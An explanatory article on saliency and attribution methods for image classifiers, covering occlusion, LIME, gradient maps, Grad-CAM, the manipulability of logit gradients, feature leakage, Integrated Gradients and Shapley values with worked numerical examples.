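# Saliency maps and SHAP for image classifiers: what highlighted pixels can and cannot tell a user

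## What a saliency map is and how one is made

A saliency map is an image whose colours represent scores for how much each part of a picture mattered to an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". These scores are called attribution scores. In a map of a dog photograph, the face might be red and everything else blue. Saliency maps are also called heatmaps, sensitivity maps or pixel attribution maps.

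The need for saliency maps arose with deep neural networks such as AlexNet, which in 2012 beat its competitors by a wide margin at classifying ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) says these networks are hard to interpret directly because they compute through many layers and because their inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. A saliency map links the network's output to places in the image, without describing the layers in between.

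### The classifier

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) writes it as a function from $\mathbb{R}^D$ to $\mathbb{R}^C$, with $D$ inputs and $C$ classes. When a user picks one class, the classifier becomes a function from the pixels to a single number, that class's logit. A saliency map concerns only that number, so the same photograph has one map per class.

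A last step, the softmax, converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ball, which makes the cat probability about 0.71. If a change to the picture lowers the dog logit to 0 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the cat probability rises to 0.91, although the evidence for a cat is the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using logits when they generated images typical of a class, and they also used logits for their saliency maps. Other methods use the probability, so two maps of the same image may be based on different quantities.

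Most of the methods below were developed for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a network in which second-layer feature maps responded to corners and edges, some fourth-layer maps to dog faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer maps to whole objects.

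### Covering parts of the image

The most direct way to find out whether part of an image matters to a classifier is to cover it and run the classifier again, which is called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier relied on the object itself or on its surroundings, so they moved a grey square across each test image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view. In a picture of a car, the output depended most on the wheel. They published three such examples, which illustrate the technique more than they show how classifiers behave in general.

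Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model, but it is slow. On a 224-pixel image, a square 32 pixels wide that moves in steps of 8 pixels has 25 positions in each direction, so one map takes 625 runs of the model. Bau adds that the form of the cover is arbitrary, and that one could also blur the pixels or use a circle. A single square can also miss evidence that occurs twice, since hiding one of two dogs in a picture may change the model's output very little.

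LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by cutting the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They produce many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels in grey, and run the classifier on every copy. Then they fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from the list of visible superpixels. In symbols, they look for the weights $w$ that minimise

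$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

$z$ is a partly grey copy of the original image $x$, $z'$ lists a one for each visible superpixel in that copy and a zero for each grey one, $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to $x$. To keep the result readable, the number of superpixels with a non-zero weight is capped, at ten in the paper's image example. The weights are the attribution scores. A weight of 0.3 on the dog's face means that, in the linear model, showing the face adds 0.3 to the probability.

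In their image example, the classifier's top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). Each class got its own map, and the one for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which plausibly explains why the classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Each map took around ten minutes to compute in 2016.

LIME is a local surrogate method, which means it explains a simple model that imitates the classifier near one image. If the simple model fits badly, its weights are a poor guide to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues note that one can measure the fit on the same grey copies and report it with the map.

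### Gradient maps and two variants

Simonyan and colleagues avoided the repeated runs by using calculus. Near a given image $I_0$, they replace the logit with a linear approximation,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where each entry of $w$ gives the rate at which the logit changes when one colour value changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies derivatives during training, delivers all 150,528 entries in one backward pass. Each pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 thus gets a score of 0.5, and the minus sign disappears.

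The resulting maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over changes to the image too small for a person to see, and proposed to average the fluctuations away. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

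Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with. The averaging also introduces some noise. Adding random noise to a pure white pixel pushes half of the samples above the maximum pixel value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples, and puts their proportion as high as 12.6 percent in its experiment.

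Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. The change concerns the ReLU units. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the unit's input was negative. An earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, the deconvnet, blocks it wherever the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative. Guided Backpropagation applies both rules. For four made-up units the three procedures pass the following values down:

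| Input to the unit | Gradient from above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters most because Guided Backpropagation drops a unit that was active and pushed the output down. The resulting maps have crisp outlines, but they no longer show the derivative of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* reports that the method later failed a test of whether its maps depend on the trained model.

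### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The methods in this family stop at the last convolutional layer instead of going down to the pixels. That layer is deep enough to respond to object parts and still retains information about position.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the idea as class activation mapping, or CAM. It works for networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer over all positions, then compute the logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Since the order of averaging and summing makes no difference, one can apply the same weights to the feature maps before averaging, which gives a grid of scores for the class. Networks that end differently must first be rebuilt and retrained, which can make them less accurate. On ImageNet, the rebuilt VGG-16 misclassified 33.4 percent of images, compared with 30.4 percent for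 the original.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed that restriction by taking the weights from gradients. For a class $c$ with logit $y^c$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to every entry of every feature map.
3. Average these derivatives over the $Z$ positions of each feature map. The average is the weight of that feature map for class $c$:

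$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring cells with gradual blends, and lay it over the photograph.

A toy case with two feature maps of four cells each shows the arithmetic. Suppose the derivatives average 0.5 for $A^1$ and −1 for $A^2$:

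$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 4 & 0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -3\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The upper left cell is brightest, and the lower left is half as bright. The −3 at the upper right, the largest number in the sum by magnitude, becomes zero in the last step. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they want the areas that support the class, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well. A dark area in a Grad-CAM map can therefore be neutral or count against the class.

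Averaging the derivatives in step 3 is a rule of thumb. Bau says Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification, only the observation that it works in practice. Grad-CAM takes little computation, just one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

The map is also coarse. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResNet, a family of convolutional networks, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018) lists the output of ResNet's last convolutional stage as a 7 by 7 grid. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map has only 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels. Its soft contours come from the interpolation, so a red area that seems to follow the curve of an ear does so by accident. For VGG-16 and AlexNet, Selvaraju and colleagues give a 14 by 14 grid, whose cells each cover 16 by 16 pixels on an image of the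 same size.

Besides position, Grad-CAM discards information about which feature maps responded in each cell. In the 50-layer ResNet, the last stage has 2,048 feature maps, so each cell holds 2,048 values before step 4 sums them into a single score. If one map responds to fur and another to a round shape, the score doesn't show which of them contributed to it.

Two other methods divide the model's output among the parts of the image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction. These values are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as a black one, to the actual image.

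### From scores to colours

Every method produces a grid of numbers, and someone must choose how to display them as colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that this choice strongly affects the impression a map makes. One choice is whether to show the sign of each score or only its size. On ImageNet, absolute values gave them clearer pictures, possibly because the sign depends on the setting. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. The sign is useful for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard dataset.

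A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, so the map may come out almost entirely black unless extreme values are capped, for instance at the 99th percentile. Some methods also multiply the scores by the pixel values. This makes the map sharper, but part of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since its edges can appear in the map even where the scores contain none. If black has the value zero, the product is also zero for every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it.

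Grad-CAM maps are usually rescaled to the range 0 to 1, as *Saliency Maps* describes. The strongest cell then gets the full colour whether its score was 2 or 0.02, so equally red patches on two photographs do not imply equally strong evidence.

### Three questions a viewer may bring

Someone who sees a red patch on a pomeranian's face may want to know where the evidence for the class lies. Zeiler and Fergus asked this question when they set out to separate the object from its surroundings. A rough map may be enough to answer it. Bau considers Grad-CAM's fuzzy output often good enough to see which area a network relies on.

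The map may also not show which property of the highlighted area the classifier uses. The face has a colour, a texture, an outline and a pair of eyes, all in the same place. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the map highlighted the cat in a photograph, but they could not tell from it why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a harder case, a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". The tone is everywhere in the picture, so no selection of superpixels can express it.

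Or the viewer may want to know what the model will do on another photograph, or on this one with something changed. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust that a model will behave reasonably once it is in use. The second kind depends on images nobody has seen yet. A saliency map is made for one image and one class, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would still output "pomeranian" if the dog turned its head away.

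## What a gradient map measures

A gradient map scores each pixel by its sensitivity, the rate at which the model's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Viewers tend to read the score as the pixel's contribution, meaning how much its presence changes the output. The two differ even in a simple model. Suppose a logit is $S = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the two pixels have the values 0.1 and 0.9. The sensitivities are 3 and 1, so the first pixel is three times as bright in the map. If an absent pixel is black (zero), the contributions are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel contributes three times as much as the first.

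Computing a contribution requires a baseline, the value that replaces the missing pixel. With a white baseline, where every pixel has the value 1, the contributions in the same example are −2.7 and −0.1. A sensitivity needs no baseline, which makes gradient maps easy to produce, but it only describes tiny changes to the image. A viewer who wonders whether the dog's ear mattered is usually thinking of a much larger change, such as removing the ear.

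### Saturation

The gap between sensitivity and contribution is widest where the output has stopped responding to an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. A gradient map therefore gives the input a score of zero, even though only the input could have raised the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats this as violating a basic requirement: if an image and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a non-zero score. Guided Backpropagation fails in the same way because it also blocks the gradient at a unit whose input was negative.

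The gradient can also understate an input's effect where the curve is nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the function $1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, but that changes nothing here because the input is 1. In the ReLU example, the product is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

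In an image classifier, a unit that responds to dog faces might reach its maximum output once both eyes and the muzzle are visible. Slight changes to the muzzle would then not affect the output, and a patch of grass that still weakly affected it would appear brighter than the face in the gradient map. *Null importance* (2026) found a related effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the gradient maps of correctly classified images were close to zero. Rescaling such a map for display would hide how small its scores are.

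Zero is arguably the correct answer for a user who wants to know about slight changes, since a slight change at $x = 2$ leaves the output as it was. Saturation is a problem for people who use gradient maps to read off contributions, as most viewers do. The usual repair is to compare the input with a baseline, but the score then depends on the choice of baseline, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. In the ReLU example, the input gets a credit of 1 against a baseline of 0, and no credit against a baseline of 1.5, where the output is already 1. Integrated Gradients, which the next section explains, is a repair of this kind.

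### Adding the same amount to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single logit may have nothing to do with how the model classifies. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. If that amount depends on the image, adding it can change the logits' gradients without changing the probabilities.

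We can build a second classifier from the one in the first section, which has logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ball, by adding 5 times the value of pixel 1 to every logit. If pixel 1 has the value 0.4, each logit rises by 2. The gradients in the table are made up.

| | Cat | Dog | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, first classifier | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit, second classifier | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability, both classifiers | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
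| Logit gradient for pixel 1, first classifier | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Logit gradient for pixel 1, second classifier | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The two classifiers give the same probabilities for every image. But if no other pixel has a gradient above 1, pixel 1 is faint in the first classifier's map for "cat" and the brightest point in the second's. Srinivas and Fleuret apply the same trick to the whole image. They add the same arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit, which adds $\nabla g(x)$ to every logit gradient, so they can make the map look like almost anything by choosing $g$.

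*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made such an alteration to VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer, so the problem is not limited to pixel-level maps. For one photograph with lines drawn on grass, the altered network's heatmap for the logit highlighted the upper left corner, while the other heatmaps highlighted the lines. The heatmaps based on probabilities did not change after the alteration.

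This is a demonstration of what is possible, and someone had to alter the network on purpose. Logit gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object, which is odd if they are as arbitrary as the argument allows. Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation. One can read a logit as a statement about how typical an image is of its class, by defining

$$p(x \mid y = i) \propto \exp f_i(x)$$

where $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The gradient of the logit then gives the direction in which the image becomes more typical of the class under this implicit model of what such images look like. If the implicit model is roughly right about real images, its gradients will follow the shapes of real objects. They would do so whether or not those shapes are what separates one class from another.

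To test the idea, they trained several versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained with an extra term that brought the implicit model closer to the real images, and another with a term that pushed it away. They then replaced the pixels that had the lowest gradient scores with the image's mean pixel value and measured how well accuracy held up. Gradients from the first version were better at identifying pixels the network could do without than gradients from the ordinary network, and gradients from the second version were the worst.

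Srinivas and Fleuret also used all these gradients to choose which pixels the ordinary network could do without. Gradients from the version with the better implicit model identified these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This result is more telling because it is hard to explain if a gradient map mainly describes the network it comes from. Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why ordinary training should produce a good implicit model at all, and they advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients.

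### Probabilities and logit differences

The obvious reply is to differentiate something that the shift cannot affect. The difference between the cat and dog logits has a gradient of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for pixel 1 in the first classifier, and 5.1 − 5.3 = −0.2 in the second. The probability also works. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

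The probabilities add up to one, so anything added to all the logit gradients appears once in each term of the bracket and cancels. For pixel 1 and "cat", the result is about −0.03 in both classifiers. It is negative because brightening pixel 1 raises the dog logit faster than the cat logit, which lowers the cat probability.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using probabilities because two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and probability gradients near an image but very different logit gradients. It seems reasonable to require that classifiers that behave identically get identical maps. Gradients of single logits can violate this requirement, unlike gradients of probabilities or logit differences.

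Both alternatives have drawbacks. A logit difference requires a rival class, and the choice of rival can change the sign of a pixel's score. Pixel 1 counts against "cat" when the rival is "dog" (−0.2) but in favour of it when the rival is "ball" (0.3). Using probabilities brings back saturation. With two classes, the probability gradient is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $P(1-P)$. This factor is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided ($P = 0.5$) and about 0.001 when $P$ is 0.999, so it makes the scores about 250 times smaller when the classifier is nearly certain.

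Srinivas and Fleuret also show that one can manipulate gradients after the softmax. Their example uses the loss, the penalty that training minimises, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Adding a fast, shallow ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but its gradient by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient can change by 10. This objection is weaker than the logit shift because the two models are only almost identical, but it shows that nearly equal behaviour does not ensure similar gradients, whichever output one picks.

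The theoretical weakness of logits doesn't seem decisive in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient methods varied considerably between the two choices. Logits led to better localisation, both for gradient methods and for methods that add up gradients along a path. The paper also notes that work on attribution often doesn't distinguish clearly between the two. A gradient map that doesn't specify which was used is incomplete, because the reader can't tell which quantity the pixels are supposed to affect.

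### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

On ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a classifier needs, so it is hard to tell when a map is wrong. To get around this, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset called BlockMNIST in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other is a null block containing a square made of straight and slanted lines, which appears in both classes and carries no information about the label. The digit appears at the top or bottom at random.

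Shah and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet and a simpler fully connected network on these images. They trained each network once in the standard way and once with adversarial training, which alters the training images with small perturbations chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible. All the models classified 99.99 percent of the test images correctly. Setting the whole null block to zero changed almost none of the predicted labels. One would therefore expect the gradient maps to highlight the digit and leave the null block dark.

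The maps of the adversarially trained models did so. Those of the standard models highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues propose feature leakage, the hypothesis that the gradient at one image also highlights places where the evidence lies in other images of the dataset. The null block would then light up because other images have a digit there. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The null block still had the same lines, but the standard models' maps now highlighted only the digit, so the line pattern alone can't have caused the highlighting.

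A simple example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an image has ten pixels. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A model that adds up the first five pixels classifies every image correctly. Its gradient is 1 at each of those five pixels in every image, even though four of them are zero. Relative to a baseline of zero, only the pixel that carries the label contributes to the model's output.

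A linear model like this one has the same gradient for every image, so its gradient map cannot show where the evidence is in a particular image. Shah and colleagues proved that the problem can persist in a network flexible enough to avoid it. An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a widest-margin solution whose gradients are equally large at all the positions where evidence can occur and zero elsewhere. The proof concerns gradients of the loss, so the problem is not limited to gradients of logits. Standard networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-pixel data, also gave the five positions equal weight, while an adversarially trained network highlighted the correct one.

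A bright null block may accurately show sensitivity, since making the block look more like a digit could well change the output. Shah and colleagues grant that this seems natural in hindsight, but they consider it misleading because people use such maps to find which regions of the given image were relevant to the prediction. A viewer who sees a bright square of lines will conclude that the model relies on the lines.

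It is less clear that the model ignores the null block altogether. Shah and colleagues also found leakage in five other methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The occlusion result is surprising because that method covers part of the image and runs the model again. If covering part of the null block changes the output, the output depends on that block to some extent. The unchanged labels don't rule out this dependence, because a logit can change quite a lot without another class overtaking it.

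Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, interpret leakage this way, as a fault of the model that the map correctly displays. They measured it as the size of the Integrated Gradients scores in the null block, which should ideally be zero. A standard model had a leakage of 3.657. Adversarial training with one-step perturbations lowered this only to 3.324, and training with perturbations refined over many steps lowered it to 2.313, a 37 percent reduction. This is a smaller improvement than the clean maps in Shah and colleagues' paper suggest. A model trained with a penalty on large gradients withstood attacks better than the standard model but still had a leakage of 3.461, so Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks is not enough to suppress leakage. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of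 Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also found substantial leakage in an accurate standard model.

BlockMNIST is artificial, so Shah and colleagues also ran a test on real images. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients, made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked, and trained a new model on each. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the model trained on the bottom-ranked pixels was more accurate whenever the datasets kept less than about 40 percent of the pixels. For adversarially trained models, the top-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy. They also did so for one standard model, a fully connected network tested on photographs of house numbers. The test assumes that the new models learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation.

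### Adversarial training as a remedy

Adversarially trained models have cleaner gradients. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain that this is because robust models are less sensitive to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that turn it into another realistic image. Their gradients therefore point mostly towards realistic changes, which people recognise as parts of objects. But adversarial training produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

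Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026, tried to improve on adversarial training. They begin with a model that has a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. If the slope $H'$ changes quickly, two nearly identical images get different maps. To make the gradient vary more slowly, they insert a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block of the network. It blurs each feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G$, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

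$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G(A))$$

The study compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total score. Output-side instability measures how much the map changes relative to the logits under small perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged, so lower values are better.

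| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
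| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, though barely so on ImageNette. It also made them more stable when the researchers added random noise to the image, and smoothing improved this further. But adversarial training increased output-side instability, and smoothing reversed only part of that increase, very little of it on CIFAR-10. The ordinary models had the lowest output-side instability on all three datasets and were also much more accurate. On ImageNette, the model with smoothed maps was almost 30 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

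Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a map from each of the three models, and did not know which model a map came from. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted the classification based on the map. Average ratings for sufficiency were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing, and those for trust were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58 percent chose the smoothed model's map as the most comprehensible, 27 percent the adversarial model's and 15 percent the ordinary model's.

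These differences are large and statistically clear, but they measure the students' opinions of the maps. A rating of 3.33 for sufficiency means students leaned slightly towards agreeing that they had enough information to understand the decision. The study did not check whether they understood it, for example by asking them to predict the model's output for a changed image or to say which feature it had used. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", a judgement about the picture that requires no knowledge of the model. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports a user study explicitly based on judgements of this kind. The researchers told participants nothing about explanations or attribution methods, and asked them only to compare images by criteria such as how well they highlighted the object.

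The trust ratings are also hard to interpret because the students reported more trust in the classifications of the less accurate model. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed model misclassified 19.2 percent of the test images and the ordinary model misclassified 9.1 percent.

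## What SHAP and Integrated Gradients measure

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both try to measure how much each pixel or region contributes to the classifier's output. Each method takes the difference between the outputs for the image and for a baseline, and divides it among the pixels or regions. If the dog probability is 0.9 for a photograph and 0.1 for a black baseline image, the scores should add up to 0.8. This property is called completeness, and the sensitivities in a gradient map generally lack it. For example, the sensitivities in the model $S = 3x_1 + x_2$ are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, but with pixel values of 0.1 and 0.9 the output is only 1.2 higher than for a black image.

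### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the saturation problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, the path consists of copies of the photograph that gradually brighten from black to normal. For an image $x$, a baseline $x'$ and an output $F$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

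The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is how much the pixel value changes from the baseline. In the saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ with $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

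In practice, one adds up gradients at evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that it takes 20 to 300 points to bring the error within 5 percent, and recommends checking that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. In the saturation example, five points give a score of 0.8 instead of 1, so the check would show that five are too few. But a correct sum doesn't show that the right pixels got the credit, because moving 0.3 from the dog to the grass leaves the sum unchanged.

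Other paths on which every pixel moves from its baseline value to its image value without reversing direction also satisfy completeness, but they divide the total differently. The paper's argument for the straight path is symmetry. Two pixels that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the image and the baseline should get equal scores. The straight path is the only single path that guarantees this for every model, though methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also guarantee it.

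The two methods can disagree. Suppose the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is 0 for both inputs, and the image has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is always the smaller number on the straight path from the baseline to the image. The Shapley value gives each input one half because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

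### Shapley values

The Shapley value treats the regions of an image as players who share a payoff. The payoff $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. To produce such an image, one can keep the pixels inside $S$ and take all the others from a baseline image $x_0$. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write this as

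$$x_S = m(S) \odot x + (1 - m(S)) \odot x_0$$

where $m(S)$ is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has three regions: the head (H), a name tag on the collar (T) and the sky (S). The classifier gives these dog probabilities:

| Visible regions | None | H | T | S | H, T | H, S | T, S | H, T, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
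| Dog probability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If we reveal the regions one at a time, the increase from revealing the head depends on the order. The head adds 0.4 when it is revealed first and 0.5 when the tag is already visible. Its Shapley value is the average increase over all possible orders.

| Order | Head adds | Tag adds | Sky adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, T, S | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
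| H, S, T | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| T, H, S | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| T, S, H | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| S, H, T | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| S, T, H | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the full image and the empty one. For $n$ regions, the same average in one formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

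Here $N$ is the set of all regions, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before region $i$. With three regions, this share is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other regions, and 1/6 when it contains one of them. For the head, the formula gives 0.4/3 + 0.5/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.5/3 = 0.45.

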